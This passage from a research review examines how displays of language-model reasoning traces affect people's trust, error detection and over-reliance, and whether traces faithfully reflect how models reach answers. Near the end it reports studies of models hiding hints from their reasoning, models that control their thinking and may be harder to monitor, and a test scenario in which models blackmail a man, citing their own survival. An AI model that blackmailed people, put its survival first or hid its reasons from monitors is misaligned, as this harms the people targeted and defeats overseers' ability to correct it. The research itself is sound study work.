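The factual questions also make the formats harder to compare. The team planted errors in them only for Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts, because the other formats didn't allow a clean change to a fact. So all the flawed plain chains were about maths or puzzles, while some of the flawed Least-to-Most traces were about facts. If equal numbers of people worked on each set, about 17 of the 26 correct plain chains answered factual questions. The low false alarm rate for plain chains may be partly due to those questions. The problem doesn't affect the comparison of localisation scores between plain chains and Plan-and-Solve, because neither format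 had flawed factual traces.

People also saw the problem containing the planted errors six times, so after reading one correct trace, they could spot a flawed one by its different numbers. Random ordering spreads this advantage across the formats, but the repetition makes errors easier to notice in all of them, which may be why verification accuracy was so high.

### Understanding and trust in the same study

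The other two parts of the experiment support only modest conclusions. To test structural understanding, the team asked readers which step marked a change of approach, which mattered most and which introduced an important supporting fact. These questions often had no clear right answer, so the results mostly measure agreement between readers. Readers agreed only weakly on the most important step, whatever the format, and agreed least with Buffer of Thoughts.

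For changes of approach, the team counted how many people named any step at all. With Plan-and-Solve, 30 people (60%) did, compared with 29 (58%) with the plain chain. A high score isn't necessarily good, because "none" would be the right answer for a plain chain that never changes approach.

People said they would rely most on the plain chain, with an average of 4.04 out of 5, followed by Plan-and-Solve at 3.88. They were 0.2 points less inclined to verify Plan-and-Solve than the plain chain, a difference that could easily be chance. Lim and colleagues describe high trust combined with low willingness to verify as a calibration risk. But they planted errors only in the error-finding problem, so the reasoning that people rated here was correct and relying on it was appropriate. We can't tell from the ratings whether people would have trusted flawed reasoning less.

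### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The studies share words such as "format" and "structure" but use them for different things:

| | Zhou and colleagues | Lim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | The screen | How the model organised the text |
| What stayed the same | The worked solution | The screen |
| Formats seen by each person | One | Six |
| Problems with planted errors, per person | Nine | One, shown in six versions |
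| Share of flawed traces | 90% | About half |
| Kinds of error | Nine | Two |

Both main findings could therefore be true. The solutions that Zhou and colleagues turned into graphs were ordinary step-by-step explanations, much like the plain chain that did best in the other study. A designer could apply both results by having the model reason plainly and showing its reasoning with a summary, colours and a graph. Neither team tested whether a better display would also help readers of Plan-and-Solve.

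Scores from the two studies can't be compared directly. Students who read plain text had a localisation accuracy of 66%, while readers in the other study found the error in 88% of flawed plain-text chains. That difference is larger than the one between graph and text among the students. Seeing the same problem several times and choosing the step from a list instead of typing it in probably helped the readers in the other study. We therefore can't tell from the scores of 85% for a graph and 57% for Plan-and-Solve which format is better.

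### The same argument as a graph and as text

A later experiment, *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), controlled better for the effect of the screen. It had GPT-5.4 build *argument maps*, graphs in which statements support or oppose a conclusion, and presented each map either as an interactive graph or as text. The text contained the same statements, laid out with headings and bullet points much like an ordinary chatbot answer.

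The boxes in the graph showed shortened statements, and readers could point at one to see it in full. The graph group saw fewer words at first, so the formats differed in wording as well as layout. GPT-5.4 received a question with an answer, sometimes a wrong one, and argued for that answer, so its arguments were not reasoning traces.

The 204 participants each judged 15 questions in one format. One group worked on verbal puzzles, such as deducing the order of seven objects, and the other on visual puzzles that involved completing a pattern of shapes. For each question, participants gave an answer, read the argument, and could then change their answer. Five of the 15 arguments supported a wrong answer.

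On the verbal puzzles, graph readers followed wrong arguments 14 percentage points less often than text readers did. They were also 13 points more likely to reach the right answer when the argument was wrong. These differences grew to 20 and 18 points on hard questions, while the graph had no advantage on easy ones.

Greater suspicion explains only a small part of this. Overall, graph readers judged arguments correctly on 5.7 percentage points more of the hard verbal questions, a difference that was not quite significant (p = 0.064). Four of the ten hard questions had wrong arguments, so these figures imply that graph readers also rejected correct arguments about 4 points more often. At those rates, the graph would improve overall accuracy only if more than about one argument in six were wrong. That threshold is very uncertain, but the graph may not help readers judge a model that is nearly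 always right.

On the visual puzzles, graph readers did worse than text readers. They rejected correct arguments 19 points more often, and were 23 points less likely to reach the right answer when the argument was wrong. Wang and colleagues suggest that graphs suit verbal puzzles because each box can hold one inference, whereas visual puzzles require readers to match abstract statements with shapes in a picture. Participants asked for highlights on the picture. This fits Larkin and Simon's account, in which a diagram helps when it groups the information readers need to use together.

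A format that helps readers find errors may not help them understand the argument. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026), a study with 18 graduate students, compared a graph, vote counts and a debate as ways of presenting several models' reasoning. Students correctly answered questions about the main argument and the point of disagreement 82% of the time with the graph, 82% with vote counts and 79% with the debate. These results give no sign that the graph made the reasoning clearer, though the study was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

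In the larger experiment, readers were more satisfied with the format that helped them less. On the verbal puzzles, where the graph helped, graph readers were less satisfied than text readers and found the task more demanding. One complained, "Once it gets one thing wrong it's hard to follow the logic." On the visual puzzles, graph readers made worse decisions but were more satisfied and found the explanations more helpful. They also spent 28 seconds on each question, compared with 37 for text readers.

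## Trust, over-reliance and misplaced confidence

Seeing a model's reasoning can change how much readers trust the answer and how well they think they understand the problem. Fernandes and colleagues measured both in an experiment whose hypotheses they registered in advance. Each of the 559 participants worked through ten logic problems with a chatbot, in the style of the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. One group saw only the model's answer, another saw the answer with a summary of the reasoning, and a third saw the full reasoning trace, then a button that revealed the answer. The models got five of the ten problems right, so a participant who copied every answer would have scored five.

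| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Own estimate of that score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Interest and enjoyment, from −3 to 3 | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |
| Average length of the session | 43 min | 59 min | 51 min |

Summaries and full traces both raised trust and enjoyment. Summaries did not change scores, but full traces lowered them by about 0.7 problems. Workload ratings hardly differed. Groups that saw reasoning had longer sessions, but they also answered extra questions after each problem, so reading doesn't account for all of the extra time.

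Every group overestimated its score, by 1.7 to 2.4 problems on average. The estimates also barely distinguished good performers from bad ones, with a correlation of about 0.1 between estimate and score in each group. Participants' confidence in individual answers was little better. Fernandes and colleagues measured it with the *Brier score*, the average of (c − y)², where c is the reader's confidence from 0 to 1 and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and someone who always said 50% would get 0.25. The groups did worse than that on average, scoring 0.29 with answers only, 0.30 with summaries and 0.34 with full traces.

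The traces don't seem to have made people think they had done better, though. Neither their estimates of their scores nor their confidence in their answers differed significantly between groups. The full-trace group overestimated most because its members scored lower but gave similar estimates.

### Why full traces may have lowered scores

The full traces came from a different model, gpt-oss-20b. It scored the same as GPT-5 on these problems, but participants could also ask the chatbot unlimited follow-up questions, and GPT-5 may have answered those better.

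Fernandes and colleagues hid the model's answer behind a button so that people would form their own view first. They argue that this should have helped people, which would mean that full traces do more harm than it appears. But hiding the answer may instead have left some people puzzling over a long trace without knowing what the model had concluded. Timing alone made no significant difference in Sun and colleagues' experiment, but they never hid the answer behind a trace this long.

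Neither problem affects the comparison between summaries and answers alone, because GPT-5 produced both. The best-supported result is therefore that summaries made people trust and enjoy the chatbot more but did not help them solve problems.

Participants' comments suggest how a trace might do harm. About 35% of the full-trace group used the model as their main source of answers, compared with 28% of the summary group. One said they "just followed exactly what it suggested". When the model is right half the time, copying its answers pulls a score towards 5, which fits the group's 5.46. Only 21% of the full-trace group and 29% of the summary group said they worked out an answer before comparing it with the model's. Another 10% of the full-trace group found the trace a burden, and one person asked the chatbot to "dumb it down".

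### Readers who cannot check the answer

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, studies how people judge answers to problems they mostly can't solve themselves, unlike LSAT problems, which a determined reader can work through without help. The team gave high school graduates problems in maths, physics and chemistry from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Each person judged eight of DeepSeek-R1's answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct verdict.

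Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four groups also saw either R1's trace, a summary of that trace, an argument for the answer that a different model had written afterwards, or arguments for and against the answer. In the table, false trust is again the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and balanced accuracy can be calculated from the first two columns.

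| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Balanced accuracy | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| Trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, traces helped people tell right answers from wrong ones as much as two-sided explanations did. Trace readers accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers and the same share of the wrong ones. Among people who said they couldn't solve the problem at all, trace readers judged 59% of answers correctly, compared with 57% for readers of the two-sided explanation and 47% for those who saw only the answer. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces persuade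 people without informing them and that only the two-sided explanation helps them judge answers. That description of traces fits the one-sided argument better, because it raised acceptance of right and wrong answers alike.

The two-sided explanation had the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the seven-point gap could easily be chance. The traces' gain on right answers is less likely to be chance, but it is still uncertain.

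A two-sided explanation also has to include a case against the answer, even when the answer is right. In the paper's example, R1 solves an integral correctly, and the case against it lists errors that R1 could have made but didn't, such as getting −1 for a part that equals 1. A reader who can't solve the integral has no way of knowing that R1 didn't make these errors.

Readers' sense of having understood was unreliable. In 83% of cases they said the one-sided argument helped them see how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57% for the trace, although a different model had written the argument after the fact. Readers accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they didn't, but their verdicts were right less often when they found it helpful (56%, compared with 67%). Perhaps R1's traces are harder to follow when it is failing, in which case tidying them up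 would remove a useful warning.

### Ease of reading and ease of checking

*Processing fluency* is how easily a person takes in information. People tend to treat that ease as a sign that they have understood the problem, even when it comes from the clarity of the writing. A reader who moves smoothly from 120 inches to 12 feet in the flawed bathroom calculation may feel surer of the area after reading the steps, without having checked any of them.

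Fernandes and colleagues favour this explanation. In their data, people who enjoyed the chatbot more also overestimated their scores more, even after the analysis accounted for trust. This is weak evidence, because people rated their enjoyment after finishing the problems and may have enjoyed the chatbot more because they thought they had done well. The enjoyment scale also covers interest, excitement and novelty. A standard usability questionnaire comes closer to measuring ease, and its ratings didn't differ significantly between the groups.

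A different account starts from effort, as Fok and Weld's does. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people choose, not always consciously, between engaging with a task and simply accepting the AI's answer, according to what each costs and what a right answer is worth. One simple way to write this down is that a reader checks when

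q × h × L > c

Checking an answer is worthwhile when qhL is greater than c, where q is the chance that the answer is wrong, h is the chance that checking would reveal the error, L is the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and c is the effort of checking, valued in dollars. If the bathroom area has a 10% chance of being wrong, a check would catch 80% of errors, and a mistake would waste $20 of sealant, checking is worth up to $1.60 of the reader's effort. People will also check less as models improve because q falls, not necessarily because they are lazy.

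Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, adding an explanation to the AI's answer did not change over-reliance. In harder mazes, it reduced over-reliance because checking the explanation was much less work than solving the maze. The reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to check. Over-reliance also fell when the team paid more for right answers, which is hard to explain if people accept wrong answers only because an explanation sounds good.

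Vasconcelos and colleagues predict that over-reliance falls as an explanation becomes easier to understand. Fernandes and colleagues cite them as predicting the reverse, that long, effortful explanations reduce over-reliance, and count their own results against that prediction. The poor scores with full traces are roughly what one would expect from the prediction Vasconcelos and colleagues actually made.

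The two accounts make different predictions about graphs and playback:

| Display | If confidence comes from ease of reading | If reliance depends on the cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Graph with values but no calculations | More answers accepted, right and wrong | Little change, since the reader still has to work out each sum |
| Graph with each calculation written out | More answers accepted, right and wrong | Fewer wrong answers accepted |
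| Playback, with the error inside one step | More answers accepted, right and wrong | Fewer wrong answers accepted |
| Playback, with an error that shows only against an earlier step | More answers accepted, right and wrong | More wrong answers accepted, since going back takes effort |

Experiments on display formats give some support to both accounts. Zhou and colleagues' graph put the parts of each calculation together, and its users caught more errors. Coloured highlights made reading faster and made people accept more answers, both correct and incorrect, as the fluency account predicts. A single display can make text easier to read and steps easier to check, and the risk of misplaced confidence is greatest when it does only the first.

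### When the process looks reasonable

Flowcharts of an agent's work seem to carry a risk of over-reliance. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a large technology firm judged a web-browsing agent's answers using three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a short text with links to its evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. When the answer was wrong, people said so in 9 of 23 cases with the flowchart, 12 with the linked text and 15 with the checklist.

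Each format had its own tasks, so the flowchart's may have been harder. But the reasons people gave for accepting wrong answers also suggest that the flowchart contributed. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." A flowchart can correctly show that the agent visited the right website and looked for a price, even when the agent copied the wrong price. People spent about nine minutes on a wrong answer with the checklist, compared with seven with the flowchart.

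The team then added the checklist to the agent's ordinary trace, linked each item to the evidence, and tested this version on twelve other people. With the checklist, participants rejected wrong answers in 230 seconds, compared with 271 with the ordinary trace, and judged 37 of 48 answers correctly, compared with 35. The figures imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each version, but they were more confident when they did so with the checklist, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

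Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to readers' misplaced confidence. A requirement was ticked whenever the agent recorded in its trace that it had been met, even if the agent was wrong. Readers who scanned the ticks were therefore seeing the agent's own opinion of its work in a more convincing form.

### Making readers think first

Some designers deliberately add effort through *cognitive forcing functions*, features that push people to think before they accept an answer, for example by making them wait for the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such features led people to accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. People did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Lim and colleagues found a similar but less pronounced gap between preference and performance.

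Fernandes and colleagues recommend asking readers for their own reasoning before showing them the model's. A chatbot could ask "What do you think?" while it works, which would take little extra time because the reader is waiting anyway. The reader then has something to compare the trace with. One participant in the summary group already did this: "When I disagreed with the model, I checked its reasoning against my own."

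The team didn't test the idea, and its experiment gives some reason to doubt it. The full-trace group did worst, even though the answer was hidden at first to encourage independent thinking. But those participants had already read the model's argument when they reached the button, which is different from writing down their own reasoning before seeing the trace. People who chose to think first may also have been better at the problems, so their habits don't show what would happen if a chatbot required everyone to think first.

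### Showing the choices an agent made unasked

Asking readers for their own answer works less well when a request has several reasonable answers. Suppose a teacher asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for a class, and the agent assumes that every child lives in the state. The price is correct for residents, and nothing in the trace looks wrong. The teacher will notice the problem only if they think to check whether any of the children live out of state, because the agent never raised the question.

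*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helps to show the paths an agent didn't take. The 48 participants knew some statistics and looked at AI analyses of two questions, one of which was whether having children affects how often people have affairs. Experts had specified nine defensible analyses of each question, with results ranging from negative to positive. Participants saw either one analysis, always the one with the highest or lowest result, or a chart of three or nine analyses.

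Everyone gave an estimate before and after. The team measured how far people moved towards the result on the screen with

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (displayed result − first estimate)

Showing alternatives lowered the weight that people gave to an extreme result by 0.28 (plausible range 0.15 to 0.41), on a scale where 0 means ignoring the result and 1 means adopting it. For example, a reader who starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and ends at 6 has given it a weight of 0.6. People who saw alternatives also took 138 seconds longer and found the task more demanding. Three alternatives seemed to work about as well as nine, but the comparison was too imprecise to be sure.

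After seeing alternative analyses that contradicted each other, participants moved their estimates towards the middle but stayed nearly as certain. The range of values they marked as plausible was barely wider than before.

The benefit may be smaller in practice. The single result shown here was always an extreme one, whereas an agent that ran one analysis would sometimes land near the middle, where following it does less harm. Experts also supplied the alternatives, and an agent may not list its own options as well. Without help, though, only six of the 48 people named a specific alternative when asked what they would try next.

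A reader can also see an agent's choices while it works. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) built Sidecar, a side chat that lists decisions the agent has made without instructions, along with ideas worth exploring. Sixteen people used an agent with and without Sidecar to make short videos or build small web tools. The agent typically took a little over a minute per request either way. People spent 13% of the waiting time on other browser tabs with Sidecar, compared with 35% without it.

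With Sidecar, six participants noticed a decision they didn't want while the agent was still running. One of them started to see what kind of game it was building and stepped in. Without Sidecar, the same person had understood only when the finished screen appeared. Using Sidecar took more attention, but not more time. The median rating of mental demand was 5 out of 7 with it and 2.5 without, and one person described getting caught in a loop of thinking ahead. The level of detail also mattered. One designer had no use for information about the choice of algorithm, but wanted to know where the agent had got its fonts and spacing.

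Pu and colleagues didn't measure whether the finished videos and tools were better, or whether people accepted fewer bad decisions overall. Sidecar also added a chat window and suggestions, so the benefits may not be due to the list of decisions alone.

Seeing an agent's choices can increase reliance as well as reduce it. In the study for *Atlas* (2026), which concerns agents that work on long research projects, the participating researchers all said they handed over more work when they could see that the agent's decisions were relevant and productive. When the agent gave reasons for its options, one researcher took its top recommendation 80% of the time. That could be good judgement or over-reliance, depending on how often the recommendation was right.

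## Whether the display shows how the model reached its answer

Atlas's users gave an agent more work because they could see its decisions. That is sensible only if the reasons on the screen were the ones that led to those decisions. *Faithfulness* is how closely the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. A display can't be more faithful than the trace it starts from, and the software that converts the trace can add errors.

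Suppose the person asking about the bathroom adds, "My contractor says it's about 60 square feet." The model writes the flawed calculation and answers 60. A graph would show the bad division, but it would have no box for the contractor's remark because the trace never mentions it. A reader who found the mistake could correct the area, but would probably conclude that the model is bad at converting units, when it may have been matching the contractor's figure.

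### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

To test whether a chain of thought shows how a model reached its answer, researchers plant hints in the prompt. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues biased prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority figure. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the models' answers shifted but their chains of thought never mentioned the hints.

*CRoS* (2026) describes a clear way to score such a test. It uses questions that the model answers correctly without help, and adds a hint that points to a wrong answer. The score is

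acknowledgement rate = (switches to the hinted answer where the reasoning mentions the hint's influence) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

If a model switches its answer 50 times and mentions the hint's influence in 20 of those cases, the rate is 40%. Leaving out questions that the model gets wrong anyway makes it more likely that the hint caused the remaining switches.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Young then tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, and found rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. For hints that rely on a model's tendency to agree with people, like the contractor's remark, the overall rate was 53.9%. Small differences between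 models are not reliable, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 points apart.

It also matters whether the display uses the model's thinking text or its answer. With a simple keyword search, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only 28.6% of the answers. Thinking text is usually longer, so it is more likely to contain a keyword, but *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that a hint is almost never mentioned only in the answer. A tool like ReasonGraph, which draws the steps in the answer, would therefore miss many of the mentions.

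Developers' reports on newer models give some reason to expect traces to reveal less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 ranks the model among the most capable the company has tested at controlling what its thinking contains. Anthropic calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, since a model that can control its thinking may not do so unasked. Anthropic also found signs that the earlier Mythos 5 was aware of being evaluated even when it didn't put this into words.

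### Steps written after the model has settled on an answer

A trace can also mislead readers about when the model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict the final answer while the model was still writing. On easy questions that mostly required recall, the probes could predict it long before a reader of the text could. Stopping the model once the probe was confident cut the number of tokens generated by up to 80% on these questions, with similar accuracy. On hard science questions the reduction was up to 30%, so more of that reasoning seems to have been necessary.

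Playback is especially prone to this problem because a reader who sees the conclusion on the last of ten screens may assume the model reached it there, even if the model had settled on it by the second. Still, the text partly reflects the model's reasoning. Changes of direction occurred almost only in responses where the probes found a large shift in the model's expected answer. This supports marking expressions of doubt, as displays like ReasonDiag do.

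### Guessing which sentence led to which

The arrows in a dependency graph appear to show how the model reached its answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which steps depended on which by reading the model's reasoning. They used traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on 15 GSM8K problems. To check whether one sentence depended on an earlier one, they deleted only the earlier sentence and had the model rewrite the later one with randomness turned off. They counted the later sentence as dependent on the deleted one if its meaning clearly changed.

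Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree each answered 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question showed the trace up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences. Only one of the four had changed the target when the team deleted it, and participants had to pick that one after seeing what the model wrote instead of the target. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. A scientific background, familiarity with reasoning text and time spent on a question made no detectable difference.

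Agreement between participants didn't help much either. On 25 questions, at least half of them chose the same sentence, and that choice was right on 10 questions. Accuracy was 38% on DeepSeek-R1's traces but only 21% on Qwen3's. The Qwen3 figure is below chance, which suggests that some wrong options looked more convincing than the right one.

In one question, for example, a runner does three 60-metre sprints, three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer was the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model started to say what it should find first. Another earlier sentence looks like the obvious choice because it restates the problem, including the 60 metres.

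The same example shows a weakness in the test. The original question also gives the distance, so the model could still read it there after the researchers deleted the restatement. Deleting the "Hmm" sentence changed what the model wrote next, but there is no sign that it changed the distance used in the calculation. A person who chose the restatement was wrong about what triggered the target sentence but had a reasonable idea of where the number came from. The low scores are strong evidence that people can't tell what prompts a model to write a sentence, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand the calculation.

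When a graph's links come from reading the text, an arrow can safely mean "this step uses that value", but not "the model wrote this because of that". The two people who annotated links for Lee and colleagues agreed almost perfectly, but their agreement supports only the first meaning. A language model that tags the links works from the same text, so it would probably choose the restatement too, although Levy and colleagues tested only people.

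### Measuring the links by experiment

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured causal links instead of inferring them from the text. They applied one of their methods, *resampling*, to each sentence of a trace:

1. Cut the trace just before the sentence and have the model continue 100 times. Each run produces a replacement sentence, more reasoning and an answer.
2. Cut the trace just after the sentence and have the model continue another 100 times, so that every run includes the original sentence.
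3. Discard the runs from step 1 whose replacement means much the same as the original.
4. Compare the answers in the two sets of runs.

The size of the difference is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

D = Σ p(a) ln [p(a) / q(a)]

where p(a) is the share of runs without the sentence that end in answer a, and q(a) is the share with it. D is zero if the sentence makes no difference. Take the sentence that converts 120 inches to 12 feet, and suppose that 90% of runs with it end in 60 square feet and 10% in 50. Without it, 5% end in 60 and 95% in 50. Then D = 0.05 ln(0.05/0.9) + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.1), or about 2, which is a large effect.

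The same runs can show how one sentence affects another. The strength of the link is the chance that a sentence with the later one's meaning appears when the earlier sentence is kept, minus that chance when the model replaces the earlier sentence. In a problem about the digits in a book's page numbers, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the chance of the sentence "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39. Adding up all the 4s lowered the chance of a later recheck by 0.22. A graph that shows only which steps use which can't show that one step made another less likely.

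The team's other method for linking sentences intervenes on *attention*, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier tokens when it computes a new one. Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how much this changed the model's predictions for each later sentence. This aims to isolate direct effects, whereas resampling also includes effects that pass through the sentences in between.

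They applied both methods to a trace about how many binary digits are needed for the base-16 number 66666. The model first reasoned that five digits with four bits each make 20 bits. Resampling showed that the chance of a correct answer rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model began converting the number to decimal instead. The conversion gave 419,430, which takes 19 bits. Blocking attention showed that the decision to recheck the first answer was linked to the sentence where the model noticed the conflict, which was linked in turn to the explanation that leading zeros don't count.

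Resampling and blocking attention agree only loosely. Across 20 traces, the average rank correlation between their link strengths was 0.20, and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, because the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. A designer who drew the strongest links from each would still get noticeably different graphs. Blocking attention also makes the model run under conditions that don't normally occur, which could distort the results.

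| | Graph drawn by a tagger | Graph of measured links |
|---|---|---|
| A line means | The later step appears to use the earlier one | Changing or hiding the earlier sentence affects the later one |
| What it takes | The text and a model to read it | Many new runs, or access to the model's internals |
| A fact also stated in the question | Can have a line from the sentence that restates it | May have no line, because the model can still read the fact in the question |
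| A step that makes a later one less likely | Doesn't appear | Appears as a negative link |

Measuring the links takes a lot of computation. The traces averaged 144 sentences, so continuing 100 times from each sentence means about 14,400 runs per trace. If the average run were half as long as a full trace, those runs would total about 30 million tokens. Outsiders also can't do this with hosted models that hide their raw traces.

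The two kinds of graph would also emphasise different sentences. In the resampling results, plans and changes of direction affected the final answer more than calculations did, because earlier text often determines what the calculation will be. iGraph has boxes for values but none for a decision such as "convert to decimal instead".

The way researchers alter a trace also affects what they find. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences meant to discourage a model from blackmail. Sentences written by hand or taken from other traces had effects close to zero, while sentences the model had produced at that point had much larger effects. Levy and colleagues' deletions may likewise have left texts that the model would not have written. The *Thought Branches* result also suggests that a correction a reader types into an editable display like Hippo may change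 less than the reader expects.

### Judging importance from the text

A display for long traces has to decide which steps to show, and the obvious way is to have a model read the text and pick out the important ones. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested how well that works. They define a step's importance as its *advantage*, a term from reinforcement learning:

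A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is everything written so far and a is the next step. V(s) is the expected reward if the model continues from s, and Q(s, a) is the expected reward once it has written step a. In most of the team's analyses, a run earns a reward of 1 if it ends in the same answer as the original trace and 0 otherwise. The advantage is then the change in the probability of that answer. The team estimated it from 50 continuations at each step, and called a step consequential if the probability very likely changed by more than 0.1.

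Two steps in one geometry trace look almost the same. One raises a possible error in the problem setup, and the other raises a possible error in the coordinates given to point A. The first had no effect on the probability of the final answer, while the second uncovered a sign error and raised that probability from about 52% to about 94%.

Only 1.8% of steps in the main test were consequential. The best untrained judge, Qwen3.6-27B, picked them out better than chance, but its score was only about a ninth of the highest that measurement noise allowed. Training helped the judges, mostly on traces that ended in a wrong answer. In those traces, 55% to 60% of the steps that the stronger trained judges ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential, close to the best possible score. In traces that ended in a correct answer, only 8% to 16% of the top-ranked steps were consequential, and the best possible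 score was 72%.

Part of that contrast may come from an easy clue, because in wrong responses the step that states the final answer is often consequential. The judges were language models, and the traces in this test came from Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. People might do better than these judges, though Levy and colleagues' results give little reason to think so.

Du and colleagues also gave a model moral questions, with and without a cue suggesting an answer. At least one step was consequential in 58% of responses without the cue and 15% of responses with it. A graph of most cued responses would therefore show steps leading to a conclusion that the prompt had already made nearly certain.

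Du and colleagues also go too far in describing problems as effectively solved before the response begins when the model is likely from the first step to end correctly. The share of such responses rose from 24% to 61% with thinking turned on. But the probability of a correct ending takes into account everything the model is about to write, so a model that reliably works out the answer gets the same score as one that already has it. The probes in *Reasoning Theater* are therefore better evidence of when a model settles on an answer.

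For the same reason, a step can be necessary even if it has no advantage. If a model always converts 120 inches to 10 feet, writing the conversion doesn't change the probability of the answer, but the area would be wrong without it. Du and colleagues make this point themselves, using a logical expression. A display that hid every step without an advantage could hide the conversion that a reader needs to check.

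### Readable traces and useful traces

The text that helps a model most may be hard for people to read. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* compared four kinds of reasoning for training small models to answer questions about which events overlapped in time: DeepSeek-R1's raw traces, summaries of those traces, explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote afterwards, and short correct derivations generated by an algorithm. Training on the raw traces produced the most accurate model in three cases out of four.

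The team then had 100 people rate the reasoning, 25 for each kind. They rated R1's traces lowest for understanding, at 3.46 out of 5, compared with 4.56 for the algorithm's derivations. They also found R1's traces far more demanding to read. The derivations had the best ratings on most questions but were among the worst training material.

This evidence concerns training and doesn't show whether the traces are faithful. Raw traces could help a small model because they are long and varied, whether or not they record how R1 reached its answers. But the evidence does weaken the assumption that text that improves a model's performance must also make sense to people.

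### When a valid argument is enough

Someone who only wants to know the area of the bathroom doesn't need to know how the model reached its answer. If every step follows from the question and the earlier steps, the area is 50 square feet, whether the model calculated it that way, remembered it or copied it. Mathematicians accept proofs in the same way, without asking how the author thought of them. Zhou and colleagues tested this kind of checking, so unfaithful traces would not undermine their results.

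This works because the steps of a maths solution determine the answer. In many decisions, the stated reasons only support the answer, and a different selection of true statements would support the opposite one. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview applicants for an IT job, and changed the name on otherwise identical résumés. The name affected which considerations the model raised, and these affected the decision. Some of the sentences that most increased the chance of rejection described the applicant as overqualified. A reader could find that reason fair and never learn that the model was less likely to give it for the same résumé under another name.

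Planted hints seem to work in much the same way. Macar and colleagues took traces in which a hint had led a model to a wrong answer but was never mentioned, and moved the opening sentences of each trace to a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, usually without a jump at any one sentence. The word "Wait" was also 30% less common in the hinted traces. In such cases, a graph of the reasoning may have no single faulty step to highlight.

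Motives are even harder to show accurately. In a test scenario where models threaten to reveal a man's affair, some traces include statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Models often bring a deleted idea back later, so Macar and colleagues resampled the traces until this one stayed out. The decision to blackmail barely changed, with a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003, compared with about 2 in the invented bathroom example. Sentences about planning the blackmail had more effect. A graph with an arrow from "survival" to "threat" would therefore be misleading, even though every word came from the trace. Self-preservation could still be a motive, because it could influence the model without appearing in the text, as a hint can.

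| What the reader wants to know | Is it enough to check the argument? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Is the floor area right? | Yes | Nothing |
| Do the stated reasons justify rejecting this applicant? | Yes | Nothing |
| Would the same applicant have got an interview under another name? | No | Runs with different names |
| Why did the model make the threat? | No | Resampling, and runs with the suspected motive removed from the scenario |
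| Will the model convert the next length correctly? | No | Its results on similar problems |

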